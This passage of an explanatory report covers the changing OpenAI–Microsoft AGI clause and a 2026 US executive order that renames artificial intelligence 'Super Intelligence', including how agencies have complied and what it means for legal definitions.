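In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their arrangement again. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed the declaration. This addressed the complaint that OpenAI would be judging its own case, but the experts would still have faced the disagreement over what counts as AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of what its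 technology achieved.

There is no sign that research on reasoning shaped any version of the clause, though the clause may have affected research. Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had not released a paper describing five levels of AI capability, and that some people involved worried the paper would make a later claim to have reached AGI harder to defend. Billions of dollars depend on the definition of AGI, which gives the people best placed to define it a motive to keep it vague, but the paper may have gone unpublished for other reasons, including its quality.

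### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports the reason given in the order, that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

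The order defined Super Intelligence as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, so a system did not have to surpass anyone to qualify. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which is almost the same wording as the OECD's 2019 definition. Read literally, this could make the ice-cream forecast Super Intelligence under the order, although the European Commission probably does not regard that program as AI at all.

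Trump himself wanted the change. *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"* (Silverman, 2026) reports that in October he called "artificial intelligence" a "very bad and inaccurate name". A White House spokesperson told Silverman that the new name reflected the technology's promise and reinforced the administration's focus on innovation and the economy. These are reasons for promoting a product, and neither they nor the order's stated reasons included any evidence about how the systems work.

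Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, call AI a "mobilising" concept, one people use to bring about a future as well as to describe the present. They based this on 31 texts, mostly from the year after ChatGPT appeared, so they were not writing about the order. Still, the order fits their description well. The name describes what the administration hopes the technology will become, while the definition covers what agencies already have.

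Compliance has been uneven. The website *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), which has tracked the change, found that the government's AI.gov page used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and not at all by the 29th. In December, however, Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names, including a "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

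The order has changed little in law so far. The law firm Wiley noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, but warned that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and industry standards. A company's federal contract could then use a different term from the technical standard the company has to meet.

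A new statutory definition would matter more. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), so it was due on 28 November. Congress would still have to pass it. Representative Ted Lieu of California said in December that Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that had reached, or nearly reached, the high bar of superintelligence. If legislators wrote that bar into the existing definition, it would exclude the ice-cream forecast, but also most of the software that agencies now manage as AI. The laws that use the definition to direct federal research and standards would then cover much less, unless Congress kept the old term for everything else.
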